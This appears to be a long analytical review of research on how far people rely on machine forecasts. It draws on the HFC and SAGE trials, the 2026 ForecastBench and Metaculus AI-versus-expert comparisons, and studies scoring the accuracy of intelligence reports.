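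- The text describes skilled people as about four times as responsive to helpfulness as less skilled people. The coefficients give a ratio of three.
- The apparently swapped variance labels match a reversal in the formula printed beside them, so a slip is more likely than a real increase in disagreement.

The difficulty result matters most in practice. The regression suggests that analysts rely on the machine slightly less when a question is hard, but an agency that followed the discussion might assume they rely on it more.

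A larger worry is that the two groups of volunteers may not have been alike to begin with, which the method requires them to be. On questions with no chart and no model, where both groups saw the same page, Beger and Ward found average Brier scores of 0.26 for the chart-only volunteers and 0.38 for those assigned to see models. The second group may have contained weaker forecasters or chosen harder questions. If its members were weaker, their forecasts would have tended to be further from the truth, and so further from the machine's whenever the machine was right. Under this method, that gap would look like disregard of good advice. Estimating a separate prior for each half of the skill range reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, so 0.86 is best treated as a rough figure.

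### Did the machine deserve more weight in 2018?

Abeliuk and colleagues argue that people were sensible to rely mainly on themselves unless they had strong reason to think the machine would do better. When they simulated users trusting the machine more, accuracy improved on questions where the machine's forecasts were good and worsened by at least as much where they were poor.

Beger and Ward's table of scores allows a rough check. It covers the 49 questions that had a machine forecast between May and August 2018. Paid workers had joined the trial by then, but none were in the chart-only group.

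| | No chart | Chart only | Chart and machine forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Paid workers | 0.39 | – | 0.38 |

The machine alone scored 0.39, well behind the volunteers in every column. It was level with the paid workers when both were scored on the same questions. Beger and Ward conclude that the machine did slightly better than the workers, but they compare its score with the workers' average of 0.43 over all questions, including many that the machine never attempted.

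The formula for the best weight also needs the average product of the human and machine errors, which the paper doesn't give. If the volunteers' unaided score was 0.23, an average product of 0.20 would make the best weight on the machine 0.14, the same figure Abeliuk and colleagues estimated. An average product of 0.15 would raise the best weight to 0.25, and with one of 0.23, volunteers should have ignored the machine. The best weight also depends on how good the volunteers were. If those who saw the machine's forecasts would have scored a worse 0.30 by themselves, an average product of 0.20 would imply a best weight of 0.34. A low weight was therefore reasonable for strong forecasters, but perhaps not for everyone in the group.

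Paid workers had more to gain from the machine's forecasts. They were as accurate as the machine, so they would have done best to give its forecasts and their own equal weight. If the average product of their errors and the machine's was 0.25, averaging the forecasts this way would have lowered their score to 0.32. Those who saw the machine's forecasts scored 0.38, almost the same as those who didn't, so they probably relied on them very little.

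Some of the volunteers' caution was justified, because the system had bugs and its data were sometimes wrong. One question asked how much crude oil Iraq would produce in May 2018. The official figures came in PDF reports that software could not easily read, so SAGE used another source, and its chart put Iraq's production in the wrong answer band. Volunteers assigned to see the machine forecast averaged a score of 0.45 on that question, while those with no chart averaged 0.11. These groups made only 21 and 5 forecasts, respectively, but the result illustrates how wrong data can mislead people who trust the chart.

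But volunteers who could see the machine's forecasts also did poorly when those forecasts were good. Beger and Ward picked out the ten questions on which the machine beat every group of people. Its score on these questions was 55% better than the average across groups. Volunteers who could see its forecasts did 24% worse than average, while volunteers with no chart did 13% better. Nobody could have known in advance which questions these would be, so the result doesn't prove that any single decision to ignore the machine was a mistake, but it is evidence against the idea that volunteers were ignoring only its bad forecasts.

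### Did it deserve more in 2019?

By 2019 the models were doing better relative to people. Benjamin compared the two on 153 questions for which all the main models had forecasts. ARIMA beat the simple average of people's forecasts, as did PHE2, which averaged ARIMA with exponential smoothing, another standard method. The squared error of a group's average forecast can't exceed its members' average squared error, so both models also beat the average person. They fell slightly short of the best method for combining the charts group's forecasts, partly because faulty data had caused a few extreme forecasts.

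By 2019 the models had fewer bugs and handled data better, but they were also compared with a weaker group of human forecasters. Paid workers, who had only matched the machine a year earlier, had replaced volunteers recruited through forecasting sites and blogs. An expert analyst may be more like the volunteers, in which case the 2019 result overstates how much weight that analyst should give a simple projection.

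For the average 2019 participant, however, a weight of 0.14 would have been too low. Even with an equally accurate machine, a weight of 0.14 gives only 48% of the improvement from averaging the two forecasts equally. The models were better than the average person, so the right weight was above 0.5, and 0.14 would have given an even smaller share of the possible improvement. The 2019 participants' actual weight is unknown because the estimates of α come from the earlier trial, but the small gap between the models group and the charts group suggests that it was low.

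The machine and the crowd also often did well on different questions. Across questions, the correlation between PHE2's scores and those of the best human combination was only 0.3. This strengthens the case for using both, but it is indirect evidence about reliance because it concerns a crowd rather than an individual, and participants saw ARIMA's forecast rather than PHE2's.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* tested a rule for combining individual people's forecasts with the machine's. When one person and the machine agree, their answer is final, and when they disagree, a second person decides. The test used 52 yes-or-no questions from the 2019 trial and forecasts from 111 people in the charts group, who had not seen any machine forecast. Each probability was converted to a "yes" or "no", and only forecasts made at least a week before the deadline were included. The rule was right about 10 percentage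 points more often than a majority vote of three people, and it needed 28% fewer human judgments.

PHE2 alone did better still, so on these questions, letting people overrule the machine reduced accuracy on average. People also agreed with one another far more than they agreed with the machine, so a second person tended to repeat the first one's mistake. The test somewhat favors the machine, because the researchers chose PHE2 for its strong record in the same competition. They also chose the cutoff at which its probability counted as a "yes" to suit the rule, though choosing it on one set of questions and testing it on another gave similar results.

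### Knowing which forecasts to follow

Ideally, people would follow the machine only where it is better, and the 2018 results seemed to show where that was. The machine did well on killings by Boko Haram in Nigeria and on reports of hacking, where someone has to compile a count from many separate records before any trend is visible. People did better on food prices, financial data and oil production. For monthly figures, they could also use news that arrived between releases, which a model based only on past figures could not.

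An analyst could sensibly conclude from this that they should rely on the machine when it has processed data they can't easily process themselves, and on their own judgment when the situation has changed since the last figure. But the evidence is thin, consisting of two questions about Boko Haram, two about hacking and three about food prices.

The 2019 trial did not produce a dependable rule for when the time-series model would beat people either. SAGE's developers searched a large set of question and data features and found no clear relationship. Late in the trial they trained a random forest, a standard machine-learning method, to make the same distinction. It identified forecasts likely to beat the best human combination with an AUC of 0.60, which means it would rank a forecast that beat the combination above one that didn't 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was better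 at identifying forecasts that were worse than assigning every answer the same probability, with an AUC of 0.69.

Even a statistical method with the full record could barely tell in advance which machine forecasts would beat the crowd, so a participant who followed some bad forecasts and ignored some good ones was not necessarily careless. The developers thought their filter might have been good enough to remove likely bad forecasts if the trial had continued. Filtering out bad forecasts before people see them may be more realistic than expecting each user to detect them.

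How far a person should rely on a machine forecast also depends on how their own forecast will be used. SAGE's designers wanted participants to keep bringing in their own knowledge, because a crowd loses much of its value if everyone converges on the same number. The system could add the machine forecast later, with a weight learned from past results. If participants had already moved halfway toward the machine forecast, the final combination would have counted it twice. A participant who mostly ignored the model may therefore have done the system no harm. But an analyst who works alone and ignores the model loses whatever accuracy it could have contributed, because no system adds the machine forecast afterwards.

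## How today's AI forecasters change the test

The machine forecasts in HFC were projections of a data series, and strong volunteers could beat them. The systems people can consult in 2026 run on large language models, search the news, and answer questions about elections and resignations as well as prices. In public tests, the best of them now forecast about as well as the best people. Few commentators expected this so soon. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) contrasted two predictions of when AI would match top forecasters. The election forecaster Nate Silver had said 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen had said one to two, which was much closer.

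### How accurate the machines are

ForecastBench is a continuing contest with about 500 questions in each round. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from sources such as exchange-rate series and ACLED, a database of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, which come from public forecasting platforms, including INFER. The contest compares AI systems with 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024. The AI systems answer new questions in every round, so the organizers adjust all scores for difficulty before comparing them.

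In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that the top system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast (p = 0.41). Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were too (p between 0.14 and 0.16). These p-values mean only that the test did not detect a difference, which is weaker than showing that the systems and the superforecasters are equal. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, a first for an AI. The Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published the results by early December.

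Metaculus, a public forecasting site, runs a more direct comparison. Ten of its professional forecasters (Pros), chosen for their records, answer the same questions in the same weeks as AI systems entered by companies and hobbyists (bots). According to Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results*, the organizers combine the ten Pros' forecasts into one and do the same for the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions. To score the bots on a yes-or-no question, they divide the probability the bots gave the correct answer by the probability the Pros gave it, then multiply the natural logarithm of the result by 100. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means that the Pros did better.

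*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the scores so far. The last column restates each score in terms of a typical question on which the bots gave the right answer a 50% chance.

| Season | Bots' average score | Probability the Pros would have given |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 56.0% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 54.7% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 59.7% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | 61.1% |
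| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 50.6% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 50.1% |

The summer gap is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so either team may be slightly better. Four individual Pros still finished above every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

An AI also won the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, the first time one had won the site's seasonal open tournament, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). This is weaker evidence. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches. The ranking also seems to favor entrants who answer many questions, which takes a bot little effort. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, reports that one of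 the site's own bots placed 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring Cup. All 32 entrants ahead of it were among the 54 forecasters who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

### The dispute over ForecastBench

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the human scores date from 2024 and come from people who worked largely alone and rarely updated, although research has shown that teams do better. It also objects that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really about a data series. In an earlier critique, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, it argued that AI developers now know where the dataset questions come from and can tune their systems to suit.

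Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but ForecastBench does have these limits. The Metaculus comparison avoids several of them because its Pros forecast in 2026 on the same questions as the bots and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's tournaments as evidence that people still led by a large margin, but the 2026 results have since made that claim out of date.

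The objection about questions is harder to answer, because Metaculus's questions resolve within months and cover subjects as far from an analyst's work as Tesla's deliveries and the price of gasoline. In the spring, the bots beat the Pros by 3.47 points on numerical questions but trailed them by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions, the form most questions about sanctions or coups take. Metaculus warns that the samples were too small to support strong conclusions about the difference.

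Some of the machines' accuracy may come from market prices. ForecastBench supplies the recent market price with each market question, and some models mostly repeat it. Good Judgment quotes the organizers' finding that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, tested 527 entries against the market and found that 442 scored significantly worse and none reliably better, after a correction for multiple tests.

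Dominus overstates this result by describing it as losing to the price the entrants were shown. The test uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the one supplied and somewhat more accurate. On the published leaderboard, 69 of 273 entries scored higher than copying the older price would have. The superforecasters also failed the corrected test. They and Cassi's system passed only an uncorrected one (p = 0.017 and p = 0.004, respectively), so the test doesn't distinguish the best machine from the best people. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a company preprint, concludes that superforecasters add far more information beyond the market price than models do, but it uses only one round of human forecasts.

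For reliance research, AI forecasters' copying of market prices matters more than their ranking. The organizers ran their own baseline models with and without the market price, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. By Dominus's count, the median score was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Leading systems do their own research, so they should lose less without the price. But an analyst's question often has no market, and a machine that relies on market prices for its accuracy may be much less accurate on such questions. If an analyst has already seen the price, a machine that repeats it adds no information, so the analyst is right not to change their forecast.

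Researchers who reuse these questions will also have to discard many of them. Half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, which is too close to certainty to show much about reliance.

### The right weight has moved

Parity between machine and human forecasters changes how much an analyst should rely on the machine. SAGE's machine forecasts had a Brier score of 0.39 in mid-2018. For an analyst who scores 0.30 unaided, with an average product of the analyst's and machine's errors of 0.20, the best weight on those forecasts was 0.34. If a newer machine scores 0.20 on similar questions and its errors are as closely correlated with the analyst's as the old machine's were, the best weight rises to 0.73. An analyst who still uses 0.34 would then score 0.22, which is worse than the 0.20 from copying the machine.

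Older estimates of under-reliance therefore can't be applied to today's AI forecasters. The HFC volunteers gave a weight of 0.14 to a simple projection, and the national security professionals gave a weight of under 0.30 to advice from human crowds. Even Schoenegger and colleagues tested a chatbot from 2023. People may still discount machine forecasts as they did then, which would now hurt their accuracy more, or they may have started to defer to them. A researcher has to measure again how much weight people give machine forecasts and how much they should give.

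Equally accurate forecasts should get equal weight, so a forecaster as accurate as the ten Pros combined should give the ten best bots combined a weight of about 0.5. Most individuals are less accurate than such a group and should give the bots more weight. The main exception is an analyst with secret reports that the machine lacks, and no human forecasters had such reports in these public tests.

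AI forecasters also vary widely in quality. In the summer comparison, the ten best bots combined almost tied with the Pros, while all 274 bots combined scored −12.08. In the spring, Metaculus ran OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with the same instructions at two settings. It averaged 11.3 points against other bots when it reasoned at length and 4.6 at the standard setting. An analyst who gives both versions the same weight is giving at least one of them too much or too little.

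A reliance study has to record exactly which system produced each forecast and keep that system fixed. If the machine improves halfway through a six-month study and participants follow it more, the researcher can't easily tell whether participants noticed the improvement or got used to the tool. Metaculus left its own bots unchanged all season but let outside developers improve theirs.

### Control groups that can ask a chatbot

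HFC's control group had no machine forecasts because IARPA's testers didn't supply any. Withholding them no longer keeps a control group from using them, because anyone forecasting at home can ask a chatbot for a probability. De Neufville reports that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. If the Metaculus Pros do so too, the near-tie is between bots and people with AI help, and unaided people may be further behind.

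When people in the control group privately use a chatbot, reliance looks smaller than it is. Suppose people without help put the chance of a ceasefire collapsing at 30%, the study's machine forecast is 70%, and participants who see that forecast end up at 46% on average. Their true weight on the machine forecast is 16/40, or 0.4. Now suppose half the control group asks a chatbot, gets the same 70% forecast, and moves just as far. The control group's average becomes 38%. A researcher who treats that average as the unaided view, as Abeliuk and colleagues did in HFC, will calculate a weight of 8/32, or 0.25.

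Asking participants for a first forecast doesn't solve the problem, because they may have already consulted a chatbot. A participant who has done so may enter 46%, see the official forecast of 70%, and reasonably keep 46% because the official forecast contains nothing new, in which case the recorded weight is zero.

Supervised sessions or computers without outside access would prevent participants from consulting their own AI tools, but would make the study less realistic and the sample smaller. Asking participants afterwards will identify only those who answer honestly. A researcher can also use random assignment to measure what the official forecast adds to the tools people already use, which may be what an agency considering a purchase wants to know.

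People made their forecasts on ACE and HFC questions before ChatGPT existed, so chatbots didn't influence them, but today's models may have learned the outcomes in training. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave three models 568 resolved Metaculus questions and flagged 27% as probable leaks because all three models were nearly certain of the correct outcome.

Spiro also looked for signs that chatbots had influenced Metaculus's crowd. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Spiro compared the crowd's forecasts just before that month with its forecasts at the start of February 2023. The test was whether the crowd had moved toward the models' forecasts by more than its general drift toward the true outcome would explain. The estimate, which works like a weight on advice for the whole crowd, was 0.023 (95% interval −0.027 to 0.073), so the study found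 no significant influence.

Spiro puts the study's chance of detecting an effect of that size at 23% and suggests that about 500 questions would be enough for an adequate test. By the usual formula, 80% power would take about 1,300 questions. The dates are a bigger weakness, because ChatGPT had been public for only two months by February 2023 and the machine forecasts came from later models that nobody could have consulted then. The result is therefore very weak evidence about what forecasters do in 2026.

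### Different models, the same mistake

Checking one model's forecast against another's, as careful analysts might, helps only if the models make different mistakes. Spiro's study tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which come from rival companies, without web search. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 without the questions flagged as leaks. Spiro concludes that the three models behave almost like one forecaster.

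The 0.77 correlation between models' errors is less striking than it looks, because an error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If two people chose forecasts at random around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, knowing nothing about each other or the events, their errors would have a correlation of 0.86 on questions that resolve "yes" half the time. Spiro compares 0.77 with values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human crowds, taken from earlier research. A fairer comparison would calculate the correlation for pairs of people on the same 568 questions.

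The data contain clearer evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. An analyst who suspected that GPT-4o's estimate of the chance of a coup was too high, and checked Gemini's, would often have got another overestimate.

Spiro's models are old, and the error correlation may be different among current systems, but there are reasons to expect it to stay high. In a Metaculus survey after the spring tournament, the ten best-placed outside developers who replied all used recent versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 in producing their final forecasts. Combining ten bots also worked no better than combining two, as one would expect if bots tend to make similar errors, though the scores were too noisy to be sure.

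The weight on a machine's forecast that is best for each analyst can be too high for the group, because the analysts all take on the machine's errors. Suppose ten analysts each score 0.30 alone, and their mistakes differ enough that the average of their forecasts scores 0.174. All ten consult the machine that scores 0.20 and give it a weight of 0.73, which is best for each analyst. Each analyst's score improves to 0.185, but the average of their forecasts now scores 0.176, slightly worse than without the machine. With a weight of 0.35, the group would have scored 0.163. The result would be the same if they consulted ten different models that made identical mistakes.

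Researchers who score only individuals would count this as a success. They should also score the combined forecast and record which model each person used, so that they don't treat agreement among ten analysts who used the same model as ten separate judgments.

### When person and machine disagree

One way to protect people's independence is to keep the machine's answer from them until they have given their own. *The hybrid confirmation tree* does this with the rule described earlier, in which a second person decides whenever the first person and the machine disagree. Suppose each person is right with probability p, the machine is right with probability m, and their errors are independent. The rule gives the right answer in three situations, one for each term:

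accuracy = pm + p²(1 − m) + (1 − p)mp

The rule gives the right answer when the first person and the machine are both right, when the machine is wrong but both people are right, or when the first person is wrong but the second agrees with a correct machine. If people are right 70% of the time and the machine 80%, the rule is right 82.6% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a majority vote of three people. The rule needs an average of 1.38 people per question, while a vote that stops once two people agree needs 2.42.

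The rule's advantage over the machine disappears as the machine improves. If people are right 70% of the time, the rule beats the machine only while the machine's accuracy is below about 84.5%. When the machine is right 90% of the time, the rule is right only 86.8% of the time, so letting people break ties makes the answers worse. If the people make similar mistakes, the range in which the rule beats the machine is narrower still.

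The HFC test used a time-series model. In a second test, 500 members of the public answered 422 questions from ForecastBench, and the machine forecasts came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that received market prices where they existed. The rule was right about 4.5 percentage points more often than a three-person majority, and it also beat majorities of 15. The machine alone did better than the rule, as it did in all six of the study's datasets, which included skin cancer diagnoses and deepfake videos. With today's stronger models, members of the public would probably lose more accuracy by overruling the machine. Forecasters as good as the Pros have a better chance of improving on the machine's forecasts.

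An agency might accept some loss because, under this rule, every final answer is one that at least one person reached independently and can be held responsible for. The rule is also a useful benchmark for reliance studies. A researcher can collect analysts' unaided answers, apply the rule to them, and compare the results with the answers the same analysts give after seeing the machine forecast. If the rule does better, the analysts combined their own judgment with the machine forecast less well than a simple procedure would have. The comparison is fair only if the second person decides alone, because a tiebreaker who asks a similar chatbot will tend to side with the machine and add little new information.

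## Evidence from intelligence reports and the officials who produce them

To decide how far its analysts should follow a machine forecast, an agency needs to know how accurate they are without one, and few agencies do. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that the US intelligence community does not systematically score its estimates. Most reports also express likelihood in words, but a Brier score requires numbers. Researchers have worked around this by asking readers to put numbers on the words, and by using data from an office whose analysts recorded their own numbers. Others have compared forecasts from the Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM) with those of an outside crowd, and asked officials why the market's forecasts went unused. None of these studies tested a machine forecast, but their evidence comes from working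 analysts and real reports.

### Putting numbers on prose

Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010), in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, measured the vagueness that analysts often say makes their forecasts impossible to score. They asked several people to read a report and state how likely it made an event sound. Each answer is an imputed probability, a number that a reader assigns to a forecast written in words. If readers roughly agree, their average fairly represents what the report conveys, but wide disagreement means that the forecast conveyed very little.

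A 2007 National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by US agencies, judged that outside actors were "not likely to be a major driver of violence" in Iraq. Five readers put the implied chance that outsiders would not be a major driver at 70%, 75%, 80%, 85% and 85%, so the wording conveyed the probability clearly enough. Judging whether the forecast had come true was harder. One expert was certain it had not, and another could not answer.

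Experts could determine whether 144 events forecast in ten reports had happened. Eight of the reports came from the commercial publishers Jane's and Stratfor. Of the 34 events with an imputed probability of about 80%, 28 happened. Overall, the forecasts were only slightly overconfident, although Lehner and colleagues had suspected that analysts were mistaken about their own accuracy.

### Ninety-nine forecasts on the classified market

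In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) used imputed probabilities to compare reports with the ICPM. They chose 41 reports from October 2012 to May 2014, each the consensus of leading analysts from several agencies. In their fictional example of a typical passage, Country X will be "more at risk of widespread internal violence" in the next year, and Group 1 might confront Group 2's militia.

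From such a passage, the researchers wrote a market question about whether there would be a lethal confrontation between the groups before 1 January 2014. They defined this as at least 100 deaths within a week, with at least 10 on each side. They wrote 71 such precise questions and 28 "fuzzy" ones that stayed closer to the report, such as whether elements of Group 1 would "seek to confront" the militia. The market's administrators decided the outcomes of the fuzzy questions.

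Five experienced analysts who had not written the reports read them, with one to four analysts on each question. Each analyst gave a personal forecast, read the report and entered the probability it implied. They then adjusted that probability for events since publication and updated their personal forecast. The researchers compared the probabilities inferred from the reports with the market's forecast on the same day.

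| | Average absolute error |
|---|---|
| ICPM | 0.302 |
| Readers' own forecasts, before reading | 0.371 |
| Report, adjusted for recent events | 0.394 |
| Report as written | 0.416 |

Absolute error is the distance between forecast and outcome, so a forecast of 30% for an event that happens has an error of 0.70.

The market had the advantage of later news, because the reports were 13 to 237 days old when the questions were posted. But adjusting the reports for recent events closed only 0.022 of the 0.114 gap. The market's lead was also largest (0.170) on questions posted within 35 days of the report and almost vanished (0.017) on those posted after more than 50. Stastny and Lehner conclude that fresher information was not the main reason for the lead. Their conclusion is reasonable, but the delays were not random, so the later questions may have differed in other ways.

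The questions were also narrower than the reports, but this probably explains little of the gap. A warning about "widespread violence" contains no estimate of the chance of 100 deaths in a week, so readers may have entered numbers that were too high. The fuzzy questions provide a partial check, and the market's lead on them (0.127) was slightly larger than its lead on the precise ones (0.107).

Neither the reports nor the market did well in absolute terms. Only 18 of the 99 events happened, including just 8 of the 24 to which the reports implied a chance of around 70%. A forecaster who entered 18% for every question would have had a Brier score of about 0.30, compared with roughly 0.38 for the market and 0.50 for the reports. Nobody could have known the 18% figure beforehand, but analysts write about dangers that deserve a warning, and most such dangers do not materialize by a given date.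 A crude machine forecast that started from historical frequencies might have helped these analysts a good deal.

### Whose numbers were they?

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, doubts that the imputed numbers came from the reports. Each reader had just entered a personal forecast for the same question, on the same scale, and then had to extract a number from an entire report. Readers may have fallen back on the number they already had. The personal and imputed forecasts had a correlation of 0.52, and across the five readers, accuracy on one set had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy on the other. On this view, the study compared the market with five analysts doing an awkward task rather than with the reports themselves.

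The 0.98 is weaker evidence of copying than it looks, because the readers covered different questions. A reader who got easy questions would do well on both kinds of forecast without copying.

Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel’s (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, answer the 0.52 figure with an analogy. If someone predicts Toronto's monthly temperatures and then copies a weather site's predictions, the two lists will be closely correlated because both have hot summers and cold winters. To allow for this, Lehner and Stastny correlated each reader's personal forecasts with other readers' imputed ones. The average correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.43 when both sets came from the same reader. They attribute roughly 12% of the variation in imputed probabilities to readers' own views, because the squares of these two correlations differ by about 0.12.

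The 12% probably understates the bias, because it covers only the bias specific to each reader. Suppose all five readers thought a coup unlikely, and each let that belief influence how they read the report. One reader's belief would then correlate with another's imputed number, and the calculation would count their shared bias as an effect of the shared subject.

Mandel's more damaging evidence is the accuracy of the forecasts that analysts made before reading the reports. The Brier scores in the commentary appear to count only one of the two possible outcomes. Doubling them gives 0.376 for the market, 0.388 for the analysts before they opened a report, and 0.504 for the reports. Analysts working alone were about as accurate as the market by this measure. They did worse than the market on absolute error, but forecasters can lower their expected absolute error by exaggerating. Someone who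 believes the chance is 20% can expect an absolute error of 0.32 by entering 20% and 0.20 by entering 0%.

Mandel also finds that the readers slightly outperformed the market after reading the reports, with a doubled score of 0.300. This figure looks like a mistake because its standard deviation is almost the largest possible for scores with that average, and could only occur if nearly every forecast had been 0% or 100%. The figure also seems inconsistent with the original paper, in which updating improved accuracy in 113 cases and worsened it in 91.

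The evidence still shows that the probabilities experienced analysts inferred from these reports were less accurate than the market's, which is a narrower claim than the original. It does not show that the people who wrote the reports forecast worse than a crowd, because nobody asked them for probabilities. Lehner and Stastny's best argument in reply is that they measured the reports as readers understood them. Like those analysts, a policymaker brings opinions to a report and cannot see what its writers had in mind.

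Such opinions could affect the imputed probabilities because the reports were very open to interpretation. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, the imputed probabilities differed by 50 points or more. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, found that Canadian forecasts also became substantially less accurate when readers relied on their own interpretations of verbal probabilities. The market's lead therefore probably came partly from its use of numbers. A numerical machine forecast would have the same advantage over prose, even if it drew on no better information than the analysts had.

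### Analysts taking advice from a report

Stastny and Lehner's procedure was also, in effect, a judge-advisor experiment, with the report as the advisor. They counted how many revisions went in each direction instead of calculating how much weight each person gave the report.

| | Became more accurate | Became less accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Moved toward the report's forecast | 72 | 81 |
| Moved away from it | 32 | 5 |

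The readers moved toward the report in 153 of 190 revisions, which did not help them on average. They did far better when they moved away from it. One reader began at 60%, judged that the report implied 75%, and finished at 25%. Stastny and Lehner suggest that readers in such cases learned from the report's explanation of causes but rejected its conclusion.

Another possible explanation is that about 82% of the events did not happen, so most downward revisions would have improved accuracy whatever prompted them. If all 37 moves away from the reports were downward, about 30 should have helped for that reason alone. Recent news may also have contributed, since only nine revisions went against the report's forecast after readers had adjusted that forecast for current events.

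If Stastny and Lehner are right, though, an analyst who reads a language model's evidence as well as its forecast may see that the evidence supports the opposite conclusion. An analyst given only a forecast of 75% can do little except follow it or discount it. The reader who went from 60% to 25% had a weight on advice of −2.3. Some researchers raise negative weights to 0, and they would record that reader as having ignored the report.

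### An office that kept its own numbers

Analysts in the Middle East and Africa Division of the Canadian government's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat recorded numerical probabilities in internal drafts but left them out of the finished reports. The drafts meant that researchers did not have to infer probabilities from prose. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 of these forecasts, which 15 analysts made between 2005 and 2011. One example is a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

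The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their Brier score, on the scale from 0 to 2, was 0.148, while someone who always entered the overall frequency of events would have scored 0.48. Mandel and Barnes left out forecasts with ambiguous outcomes and forecasts whose wording, such as "could", was too vague to convert to a number. When they added either group back with neutral values, the score rose to at most about 0.19.

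The main fault was underconfidence, which was worse on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. The best correction using only values on the office's own scale changed 75% to 90% and 90% to 100%. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, converted the verbal probabilities in 2,013 forecasts into numbers and again found the forecasts well calibrated but underconfident.

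These results do not show that Canadian analysts are better than American ones. The Canadians chose what to forecast and attached their own probabilities, whereas Stastny and Lehner asked about events that the American reports had often not addressed directly. The Canadian forecasts were also scored more loosely. Usually a single expert judged afterward, from the wording of each forecast, whether it had come true, though two experts who judged the same sample of 50 forecasts agreed on 90% of them.

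No crowd or machine answered the Canadian questions, so comparing the analysts' score of 0.148 with a machine's score on other questions can't show whether they had anything to learn from the machine. But their underconfidence suggests that reliance studies should include a simple conversion table as a control, because the table would help analysts as much as a machine that only moved their 75% forecasts to 90%.

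### How much of a report could become a question

The Canadian study also gives the best available count of how much report content a researcher can score.

| Judgments in the Canadian reports | Number | Share of all judgments |
|---|---|---|
| All judgments | 3,881 | 100% |
| Unconditional forecasts | 2,315 | 60% |
| Unconditional forecasts with a numerical probability | 1,943 | 50% |
| Those with a clear outcome as well | 1,562 | 40% |

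Explanations of events, such as the probable cause of a crisis, made up 25% of the judgments, and conditional forecasts, of the form "if X happens, Y is likely", made up 15%. The rest were unconditional forecasts. A researcher can score a conditional forecast against the outcome only if X happens, and cannot score an explanation this way.

Careful drafting might raise the 40%, because some forecasts failed only because they were imprecise. Administrators could resolve all but two of the 105 questions that Stastny and Lehner wrote. But the two researchers had picked promising passages and took fewer than three questions from each report on average, whereas a typical page of a Canadian report held several judgments. Counting judgments also ignores their importance. A policymaker may have commissioned a report to learn why a government is behaving as it is, even if only one paragraph addresses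 that.

A clear outcome can still mislead if the forecast changed events. When a report warns of a coup and policymakers help prevent it, the warning looks like an error. Analysts often raise this objection. Lehner and colleagues propose testing it by having independent experts sort forecasts by whether they influenced events, then comparing accuracy across the groups. A study of machine forecasts would need the same check if policymakers acted on them, since an analyst who followed a warning that helped prevent the event would appear to have relied on the machine too much.

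### The story that amateurs beat analysts by 30%

People often retell the ICPM's best-known result, a comparison with the Good Judgment Project, as amateurs beating intelligence analysts by 30%. In November 2013, the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts. The study usually cited in support, by Goldstein and colleagues, covered 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, both of the company Good Judgment, put the project's lead in that study at 34.7%. They add that fewer than a fifth of the questions had closed when the column appeared, so Ignatius cannot have had the full results.

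The 34.7% figure compares two groups of people who used different methods. Arb Research's review, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, reports a third result, from a market in which the project's public volunteers traded.

| | Prediction market | Statistically combined poll |
|---|---|---|
| Public volunteers | About as accurate as the ICPM | 34.7% more accurate than the ICPM |
| Cleared government staff | The ICPM | Never tried |

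The two groups did about equally well when both used a market. Most of the gap appeared when the volunteers' forecasts came from a poll instead, which suggests that the gap was due more to the method than to the people.

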